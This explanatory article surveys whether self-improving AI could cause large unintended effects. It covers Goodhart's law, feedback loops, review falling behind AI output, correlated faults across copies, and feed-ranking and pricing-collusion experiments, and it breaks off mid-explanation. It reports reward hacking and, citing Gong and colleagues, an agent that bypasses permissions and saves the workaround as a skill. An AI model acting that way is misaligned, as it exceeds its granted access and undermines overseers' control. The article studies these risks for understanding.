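# Can AI systems that scale and improve on their own cause large unintended consequences? The evidence so far

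## What does it mean for an AI system to scale and improve on its own?

Self-improving artificial intelligence is AI that helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. Limited forms already exist. Video and shopping services retrain their recommendation software on what users click, some AI programs rewrite their own instructions, and AI companies use their current systems to help build the next ones. Researchers have asked since the 1950s where this might lead. Some now argue that within about a decade AI systems could grow and change with so little human direction that they would cause large effects nobody intended. Others regard today's self-improvement as ordinary software engineering with better tools.

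### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes on its examples, so programmers do not write the model's rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is usually called compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time.

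Reinforcement learning usually follows that first stage. The model produces outputs, people or a program score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench, for example, uses bug reports from real software projects, and a model succeeds when its fix passes the project's tests. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because real work is messier than the benchmark tasks.

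An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The harness is everything around the model, including its standing instructions, tool definitions, stored notes and the code that determines when it stops. Because a harness consists of ordinary text and code, an agent with the right permissions can edit its own harness.

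### Scaling and improving

A system scales when it gains copies, users, computing power, or permissions, such as access to a company's email or servers. It improves when it becomes better at its tasks. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a company tests a customer-service program on a thousand people and then extends it to ten million. The program is no better than before. The trial would probably have missed an error that affects one customer in ten thousand, but that error now affects about a thousand people.

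In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in theory. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that merely runs twice as fast is not more intelligent, and he mentions a growing population of artificial researchers as a separate idea. The distinction is less clear in current systems. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work longer on an answer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also counts tools, permissions and operating environment as part of what advances frontier AI. A new tool or a bigger compute budget can therefore make a system more capable without changing its weights.

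### Five degrees of self-directed change

An AI system can improve "on its own" with varying amounts of human involvement. Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what they improve and by who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, audit only results that an automatic signal has already scored, or take no part. The five cases below are ordered roughly from more human direction to less.

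In the mildest case, an operator retrains a deployed system on its users' behaviour. A video app might record which clips people finish and use this data each night to retrain the program that ranks clips. Engineers choose what the program should maximise, which data it learns from and how often it is retrained, but not the individual changes that training makes. Because the program's rankings influence what people watch, it partly shapes its own training data, creating a feedback loop.

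An AI agent can change without retraining by rewriting its own memory and tools. For example, a coding agent might fail because a program needs an unusual setting, then save a note about the setting, write a small script to apply it, and use both the following week. People still choose the model, the task and the permissions, but the agent writes the notes. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears when the session ends, whereas edits to an agent's harness, such as its notes and scripts, can accumulate indefinitely. After several months, the agent may be rather different from the one its owner approved.

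Some programs go further and edit their own code. More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that such proofs are very hard to construct. A more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests each rewritten version on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof. People supply the test and so define what counts as better. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed outside standard like this one. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of that kind, with people auditing the outcomes. In the open-ended alternative, the system would also revise the standard.

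AI can also do part of the research on its own successor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. People in these companies still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Outsiders know only what the companies publish, so this finding doesn't rule out undisclosed systems that do.

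In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and build a better successor, and the successor would do the same, with no human directing the process. There is no example of this yet. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explained the word "recursive" in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) by comparison with a family. People ask an AI to create a child, then ask the child to create its own child, and so on. Each generation might also revise the definition of "better". Zittrain sees this as a reason to expect distant descendants to differ a good deal from the first system, and also to think the process would be hard to get going. It is unclear what people would still decide. They might oversee and verify the work and keep the power to stop it, but they would no longer choose its direction.

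### From Good's argument to the current definition

The mathematician I. J. Good had the basic idea before there was any software to try it on. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. Its premises are short:

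1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this proviso, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the full sentence.

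Chalmers's reconstruction of the argument shows the gap between what a machine could do and what would happen. He breaks the argument into three steps. People will build human-level AI, that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that in turn will lead to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, by which he means a disaster, a lack of motivation, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. The argument also requires intelligence to be measurable and comparable across systems.

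The argument also assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. This may be its weakest assumption. Good's two premises leave open the possibility that the difficulty of finding each improvement rises faster than the designers' ability. Machines would then keep improving without an intelligence explosion.

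The early forecasts have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the intelligence explosion would happen by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. These misses are evidence against the predicted dates, but they do not show that the reasoning fails once a capable enough machine exists.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the vocabulary from Good onward. "Recursive self-improvement" first appears in its list with a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky, who applied the phrase to an AI designed to understand and modify itself. The most prominent current definition comes from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. There the phrase means an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".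 This definition depends on whether the AI does the work itself, rather than on how intelligent it is, as Good's did, so a system might meet it and still be mediocre outside AI research. The experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how likely that is. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to automate AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected it to need costly new data for each field.

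Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of AI self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become steadily more productive by using their own tools. There is evidence of the prosaic version, including Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but this evidence does not establish the maximalist one. The distinction helps reconcile two company statements. Anthropic wrote of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and added that it was not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems.

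### Unintended effects, misuse and scale

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the classic study of unintended effects, the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often produces something other than its aim. His answers included ignorance, error, a desire for immediate results so strong that people ignore what else will follow, values that demand an action regardless of its consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Unintended effects can be welcome or harmful. Irrigation, for example, raises crop yields, but it can also spread waterborne disease, and in some soils it leaves salt that eventually lowers those yields.

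An unintended consequence of an AI system is an effect that neither its developer nor its operator aimed for, though someone may well have foreseen it. If a company runs a feed to earn advertising revenue and knows that the feed keeps some teenagers awake, their lost sleep is unintended in this sense, but that does not excuse the company.

Misuse differs from an unintended consequence because a person wants the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and unintended effects fall mostly under the last two. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is misusing a system that works as designed. An agent that deletes a customer database while tidying up files has malfunctioned. If thousands of firms each choose to buy software that does a clerk's job, clerks' pay could collapse without anyone intending it. Some cases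 are mixed, such as a criminal's program that spreads far beyond its target.

A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a large part of a society or to institutions it depends on, such as courts, banks or elections. The term refers to the size of the harm, whereas "systemic risk" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. One faulty system in a national payment network could do societal-scale damage without being widespread. The harm does not have to threaten human survival, and the World Internet Conference puts that possibility in a separate category of catastrophic and existential risks.

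### The ten-year claim in parts

The claim is that, by about 2036, AI systems that change and spread with less and less human direction could affect whole societies in ways nobody intended. This is nearly impossible to test as a whole, because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome, but its parts are easier to check.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
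| Systems change with less human direction | People review and approve a shrinking share of important changes | People keep choosing the goals and checking the results |
| The changes cause effects nobody aimed at | Measured harm in deployed systems, or harmful drift in experiments | Self-changing systems do no worse than fixed ones |
| Systems spread without a human decision | Agents obtain copies, compute or access that nobody granted | Every expansion goes back to a person's choice |
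| Each improvement speeds up the next | Progress quickens as AI does more of the research, beyond what extra compute and staff explain | AI does more of the research and the pace stays the same |
| The effects reach a whole society | Harm crosses many institutions before anyone corrects it | Damage stays local, or operators reverse it in time |

The claim that these systems can cause large unintended consequences does not depend on all five cases in the table. A feed that its operator retrains on clicks is the mildest case, but with a billion users it might still affect a whole society. Someone who rejects Good's intelligence explosion can still consistently worry about that. Acceleration matters mainly because it would leave people less time to notice and fix a problem.

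It is also the part that relies most on forecasts. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told *Der Spiegel* in July 2026 that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on the subject, was unsure that models would ever improve themselves unaided, because they are still poor at judging their own results. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is either deluded or selling something. New data may not settle the matter soon, because Toner and colleagues found that people on each side can explain away the other side's evidence. Those who expect rapid progress can call an obstacle temporary, and those who expect a plateau can say that the tasks AI has automated so far were the easy ones.

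## Why would such a system do things nobody intended?

A self-improving AI system could cause unintended harm even if no one misuses it and every part of it works as designed. It might optimise a score that doesn't match what people want, train on its own mistakes, pass faults on to its successors, or produce more work than people can check. The argument for each is largely theoretical and depends on assumptions that may not hold.

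### Optimising a proxy objective

People can rarely measure directly what they want from an AI system, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for it. For example, a company that wants helpful answers might train a model to earn high user ratings. According to Goodhart's law, such a score becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

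Picking the highest score is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a company wants the best of 1,000 candidate versions of a program and chooses the one with the highest test score. Each version has a true value, which nobody can observe, and its score equals that value plus a random measurement error. The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

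On average, that score is about 4.6. A candidate comes first partly because it is good and partly because it is lucky. Here the two matter equally, so the winner's true value is only about 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule, which for normal distributions with an average of 0 is:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

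If the errors and the true values had the same standard deviation, a company that took the winner's score at face value would expect twice as much as it got. The winner would still be much better than a random candidate, whose true value would be 0 on average. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, only a fifth of the winner's score would reflect its true value.

The outcome can be much worse when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose one test in 1,000 crashes and records a score of 100, regardless of the candidate's true value. Testing more candidates then makes the company's choice worse, because a crash leads it to pick a candidate that is no better than average. The chance of at least one crash is about 10% with 100 candidates and almost 100% with 10,000.

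| Candidates tested | Average winning score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value if one test in 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than unselected ones. If the errors have light enough tails, true value keeps rising with the score. They also examined two reward models, which predict human ratings and supply the score in reinforcement learning. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring about the systems of that time.

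Some real training closely resembles the bell-curve example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. Optimising against the smaller models behaved much like choosing among independent, normally distributed values with noisy feedback. The possible gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

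Independence is the weakest assumption, because real errors often depend on what the system produces. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then makes answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. The Alignment Forum discussion *when is goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a test that is perfectly accurate for unusually good or bad candidates but very noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores go to ordinary candidates with large errors, even though none of the errors has a heavy tail.

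Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known examples are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe where a simple or random one would be safe. The result does not cover cases where developers notice the problem and change the objective in time.

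### Feedback loops

A system can also make its own score or training data less accurate through a feedback loop, as when the video app's rankings influence the clicks it learns from. Whether an error dies out depends on how much of it carries over each time. Suppose a model writes summaries and later trains on them. If half of each error carries over to the next round, the errors from one mistake add up to no more than twice its original size. If 110% carries over, the error is 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds. Some loops reduce errors instead. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm, and a model that trains on corrected summaries may make fewer mistakes.

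*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-improving agent could come to bypass permissions repeatedly after doing it once, even though nobody attacked it or told it to ignore them. A coding agent lacks permission for something it needs and finds a way around the restriction. The task succeeds and earns a high score, so the agent saves the workaround as a reusable skill, possibly without the circumstances that made it acceptable the first time. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks, and a model trained on records of those tasks may learn the same shortcut.

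Gong and colleagues compare this to evolution, in which variation produces different behaviours, selection keeps some of them, and inheritance carries them forward. The comparison suggests intervening at selection. If the process rejects any skill that breaks a permission rule, the workaround never gets into the collection, however well it scores. This works only while the rule stays sound. When developers or the system update the evaluator using outputs it previously approved, its blind spots can grow with each round.

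Feedback may also make the selection problem worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback loops between an algorithm and its surroundings might produce heavy-tailed errors. With some errors of this kind, raising the score beyond a certain point makes the true result worse.

### Inheritance across generations

An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. Suppose people want every generation to have a trait, such as honesty about failed tests, and each generation keeps 99% of what the previous one had. If nothing repairs the loss, about 60% is left after 50 generations (0.99^50). *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) uses a loss of 0.1% per generation, which leaves 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly compares training on AI-generated data to "a photocopier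 of a photocopier".

How soon this matters depends on how long each generation takes. If a company trained a new model every two months, 50 generations would take more than eight years. For an agent that rewrote its own notes every day, they would take 50 days.

The 99% figure is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share of the trait, that no generation regains any of it by chance, and that nobody corrects the loss. Dropping the last assumption changes the result most. If testing restores just a tenth of what is missing in each generation, the trait levels off at about 92%, and if it restores half, at about 99%.

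Experiments show some unintended behaviour can be corrected. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, all measurable with public benchmarks. In *SAHOO* (2026), a self-improvement method with built-in checks for drift broke none of its constraints during coding and mathematics tasks, but broke them 170 times across 63 truthfulness tasks.

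A system might also help correct its own errors. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that a distorted version of people's preferences could persist or drift further through successive systems. But he expects a corrigible system, meaning one that accepts correction, to favour successors closer to what its overseers want. Even if it understood their preferences imperfectly, it could tell that they would want it to understand them better. Small errors would then shrink over successive generations.

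*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this by comparing AI development to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but they cannot learn there how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, tests of an AI system may stop revealing problems before the serious ones are gone. If tests could detect only half of the trait in the example above, that half would level off at 92% while the hidden half fell to 60%, and the test results would look fine throughout. So the 60% figure doesn't predict the outcome for a system that people test and correct, but it could still describe whatever their tests miss.

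### Review that falls behind output

Correcting an AI system also requires someone to check its work. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automated AI research would produce far more text than people could read. The estimate assumes 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, for a total of about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one word in 10,000. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI compute, which has been doubling every seven months, that share would fall to about one in a million within four years.

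People would therefore have to rely on summaries from other AI systems. Lermen doubts that these would be good enough, because building a trustworthy AI overseer is an unsolved problem. People also tend to check less carefully after the first few results turn out well.

The comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect, because reviewers can check a sample of the changes. If agents made a million changes a day and people checked a random hundred, they would soon find a fault that affected 5% of the changes. But they would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a fault that affected ten changes, and one of those ten might have serious consequences.

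Software development offers an early test of the argument. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing grew by only half.

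Human review did fall behind. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. But the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when people read less of the code, but reverts capture only some faults. For a revert to happen, a developer must notice a problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Reverts miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues note that reverts also miss defects and incidents. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to come to light. A tripling of output is also a mild test of Lermen's argument, which concerns a gap of 10,000 to one.

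Human review of code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human reviewers now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that someone else reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. With results weighted by contributor, other AI-assisted changes received about as much review as ordinary ones.

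In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers who cannot keep up may become "rubber stamps". Cao would judge oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is, which revert rates do not measure.

### Shared faults in many copies

When many people do similar work, they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of form. If the assistants were unrelated, about ten hospitals would have the problem. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that no hospital has it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of affected hospitals is ten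 either way, but a failure at every hospital at once is much harder to handle.

Copies can still differ in their instructions, tools and memories, so their errors will not match perfectly, but even a partial match limits how much the errors cancel out when averaged. If each copy's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n copies has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For 1,000 copies, the average error is typically about 3% as large as a single error if the errors are uncorrelated, but about 50% as large if the correlation is 0.25. In the second case, adding more copies barely reduces the average error.

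Shared faults also weaken AI review of AI work. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1%, whereas two copies of the same model might both miss the same 10%. Firms still have a reason to use AI reviewers because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out, the cost of AI checking falls towards zero as compute grows, and human reviewers cannot match that price. Shared faults can also be easier to fix than faults in separate systems, because once someone finds one, a single update can correct it in every copy.

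## What have feeds and pricing programs that adjust themselves done?

Social media feeds and programs that set prices are among the longest-running examples of software that keeps learning from the people it affects. Both are the mildest kind of self-directed change, since people still choose the objective. Researchers have measured the effects of feeds on real users and of pricing programs in a real market.

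### How a feed learns

A feed is the stream of posts that a social media service shows each user. In a chronological feed, the newest posts come first. Most large services instead rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as liking, commenting or watching. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes.

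In simplified form, the cycle has five steps:

1. The software gathers posts that it could show a particular user.
2. For each post, a model estimates the chance that the user will take each action.
3. The software multiplies each chance by the points the company gives that action, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first.
4. It records what the user does.
5. The company retrains the model on these records, and the cycle starts again.

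Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a comment scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.001 × 30 = 0.13. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.32, so it ranks above the photo. If people then comment to object to the post, the software counts those comments as a success, and the retrained model will predict more comments on similar posts.

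Engagement is a proxy objective here because the company can count comments but can't easily tell whether a user was glad to have seen the post. People who post for a living add a second feedback loop outside the software when they watch which posts do well and write more like them.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". He explained that the software would predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends and show those higher up. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others.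 He expected people to spend less time on the site, and Fortune (2018) reported a fall of roughly 5%.

The company also had a less public motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Under the new scoring, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. In tests that August, the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

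Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured.

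Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts about health and civic matters. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it caused too large a drop in meaningful social interactions, the same score that Facebook's researchers blamed for the problem.

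The emoji weights are the best-known part of the story, but probably not the most important. Merril and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that from 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee had warned that this could favour controversial posts. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "love" had the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Comments and reshares could earn six times as many points as any emoji, and an angry post can attract many of both.

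In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and accused the newspaper of picking quotations selectively. He also argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. Defending the ranking change, a spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. If so, the change did not create those divisions, but it may still have made them worse.

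The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and when, but weaker evidence of an effect on the public. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a political party that has become more negative has a reason to blame an algorithm.

### Does ranking change people's politics?

Experiments can test this more directly. Most of them measure affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the opposing party.

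The largest trials did not find that changing people's feeds changed their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual one during the 2020 US election. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the services less, but after three months there was no detectable change in their polarisation or political attitudes. A companion trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but there was no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

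The chronological-feed result doesn't prove that ranking is harmless, for two reasons. First, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the start of November 2020, partway through the experiment, to hide untrustworthy news. These cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin, where one of the researchers who raised this problem works. The comparison group's feed therefore showed less misinformation than usual for part of the study. Second, a chronological feed has its own faults. As Tech Policy Press notes, it applies no penalty to people who post constantly, and the users who received one saw more untrustworthy content, so removing the ranking may have replaced one source of harm with another.

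Milli and colleagues asked the narrower question of what the ranking selects. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets without seeing which set each came from. According to an earlier version of their paper (Milli and colleagues, 2023), the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological set. Among political tweets the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher across all tweets, and the algorithm's choices made readers feel worse about those opponents,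 by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users didn't especially want this. They rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the anger, but largely by removing posts from the other side. The study measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, and those reactions may fade.

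In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' exposure to one kind of political post and left the rest of the feed alone. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. After three days with no changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more for others for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

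Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. A two-degree change is very small for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years' increase in American partisan hostility. It is unknown whether the effect would last, or grow with longer exposure.

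Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Moving the hostile posts in people's feeds also had no significant effect on how much they used X. In 2024, at least, X could perhaps have reduced hostile content at little cost to its business.

The most recent field experiment helps explain the null results from Meta. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of the political attitudes measured, just as at Meta. For the 1,206 who began with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative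 direction. For example, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. So an experiment that turns an algorithm off may find no effect because the algorithm has already changed whom people follow. The researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed react differently.

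Neither switch affected affective polarisation, which seems to conflict with the finding of Piccardi and colleagues. But X's algorithm changed the whole mix of posts, adding much more entertainment, whereas the browser extension moved only hostile posts. Opinions on a current event may also shift more easily in a few weeks than feelings about a party. The results are compatible if hostile posts polarise people but X's algorithm changed exposure to them too little to have a detectable effect.

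None of these experiments could detect the effect that worried Facebook's researchers most, which was that the ranking changes what people post. If a Polish party makes its posts angrier because the ranking favors anger, users in both the treatment group and the control group see angrier posts, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the change. The trials measure how a different feed affects one person when the rest of the platform stays the same, so they could miss a large effect on everybody.

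### How pricing programs settle on high prices

Pricing programs can harm customers by independently learning to charge more than competition would normally allow. This can happen without any agreement between their owners or messages between the programs. Economists call it algorithmic collusion, an idea that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates to around 2015.

A small example shows why this can happen. Two petrol stations each earn €10,000 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercut the other, it would win customers for a week, until its rival responded with a price war that lasted two more weeks.

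| Choice | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price high | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Undercut the rival | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

A program that counted only the first week's profit would undercut, but one that counted all three weeks equally would keep its price high, because it would lose more in the price war than it gained in the first week. If the program gives each week's profit a fraction δ of the previous week's weight, undercutting pays only when δ + δ² is less than 1, which means δ is below about 0.62.

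Programs can discover this by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how profitable each price will be in each situation, such as after a rival's price cut. It sometimes tries a price at random and then updates the estimate:

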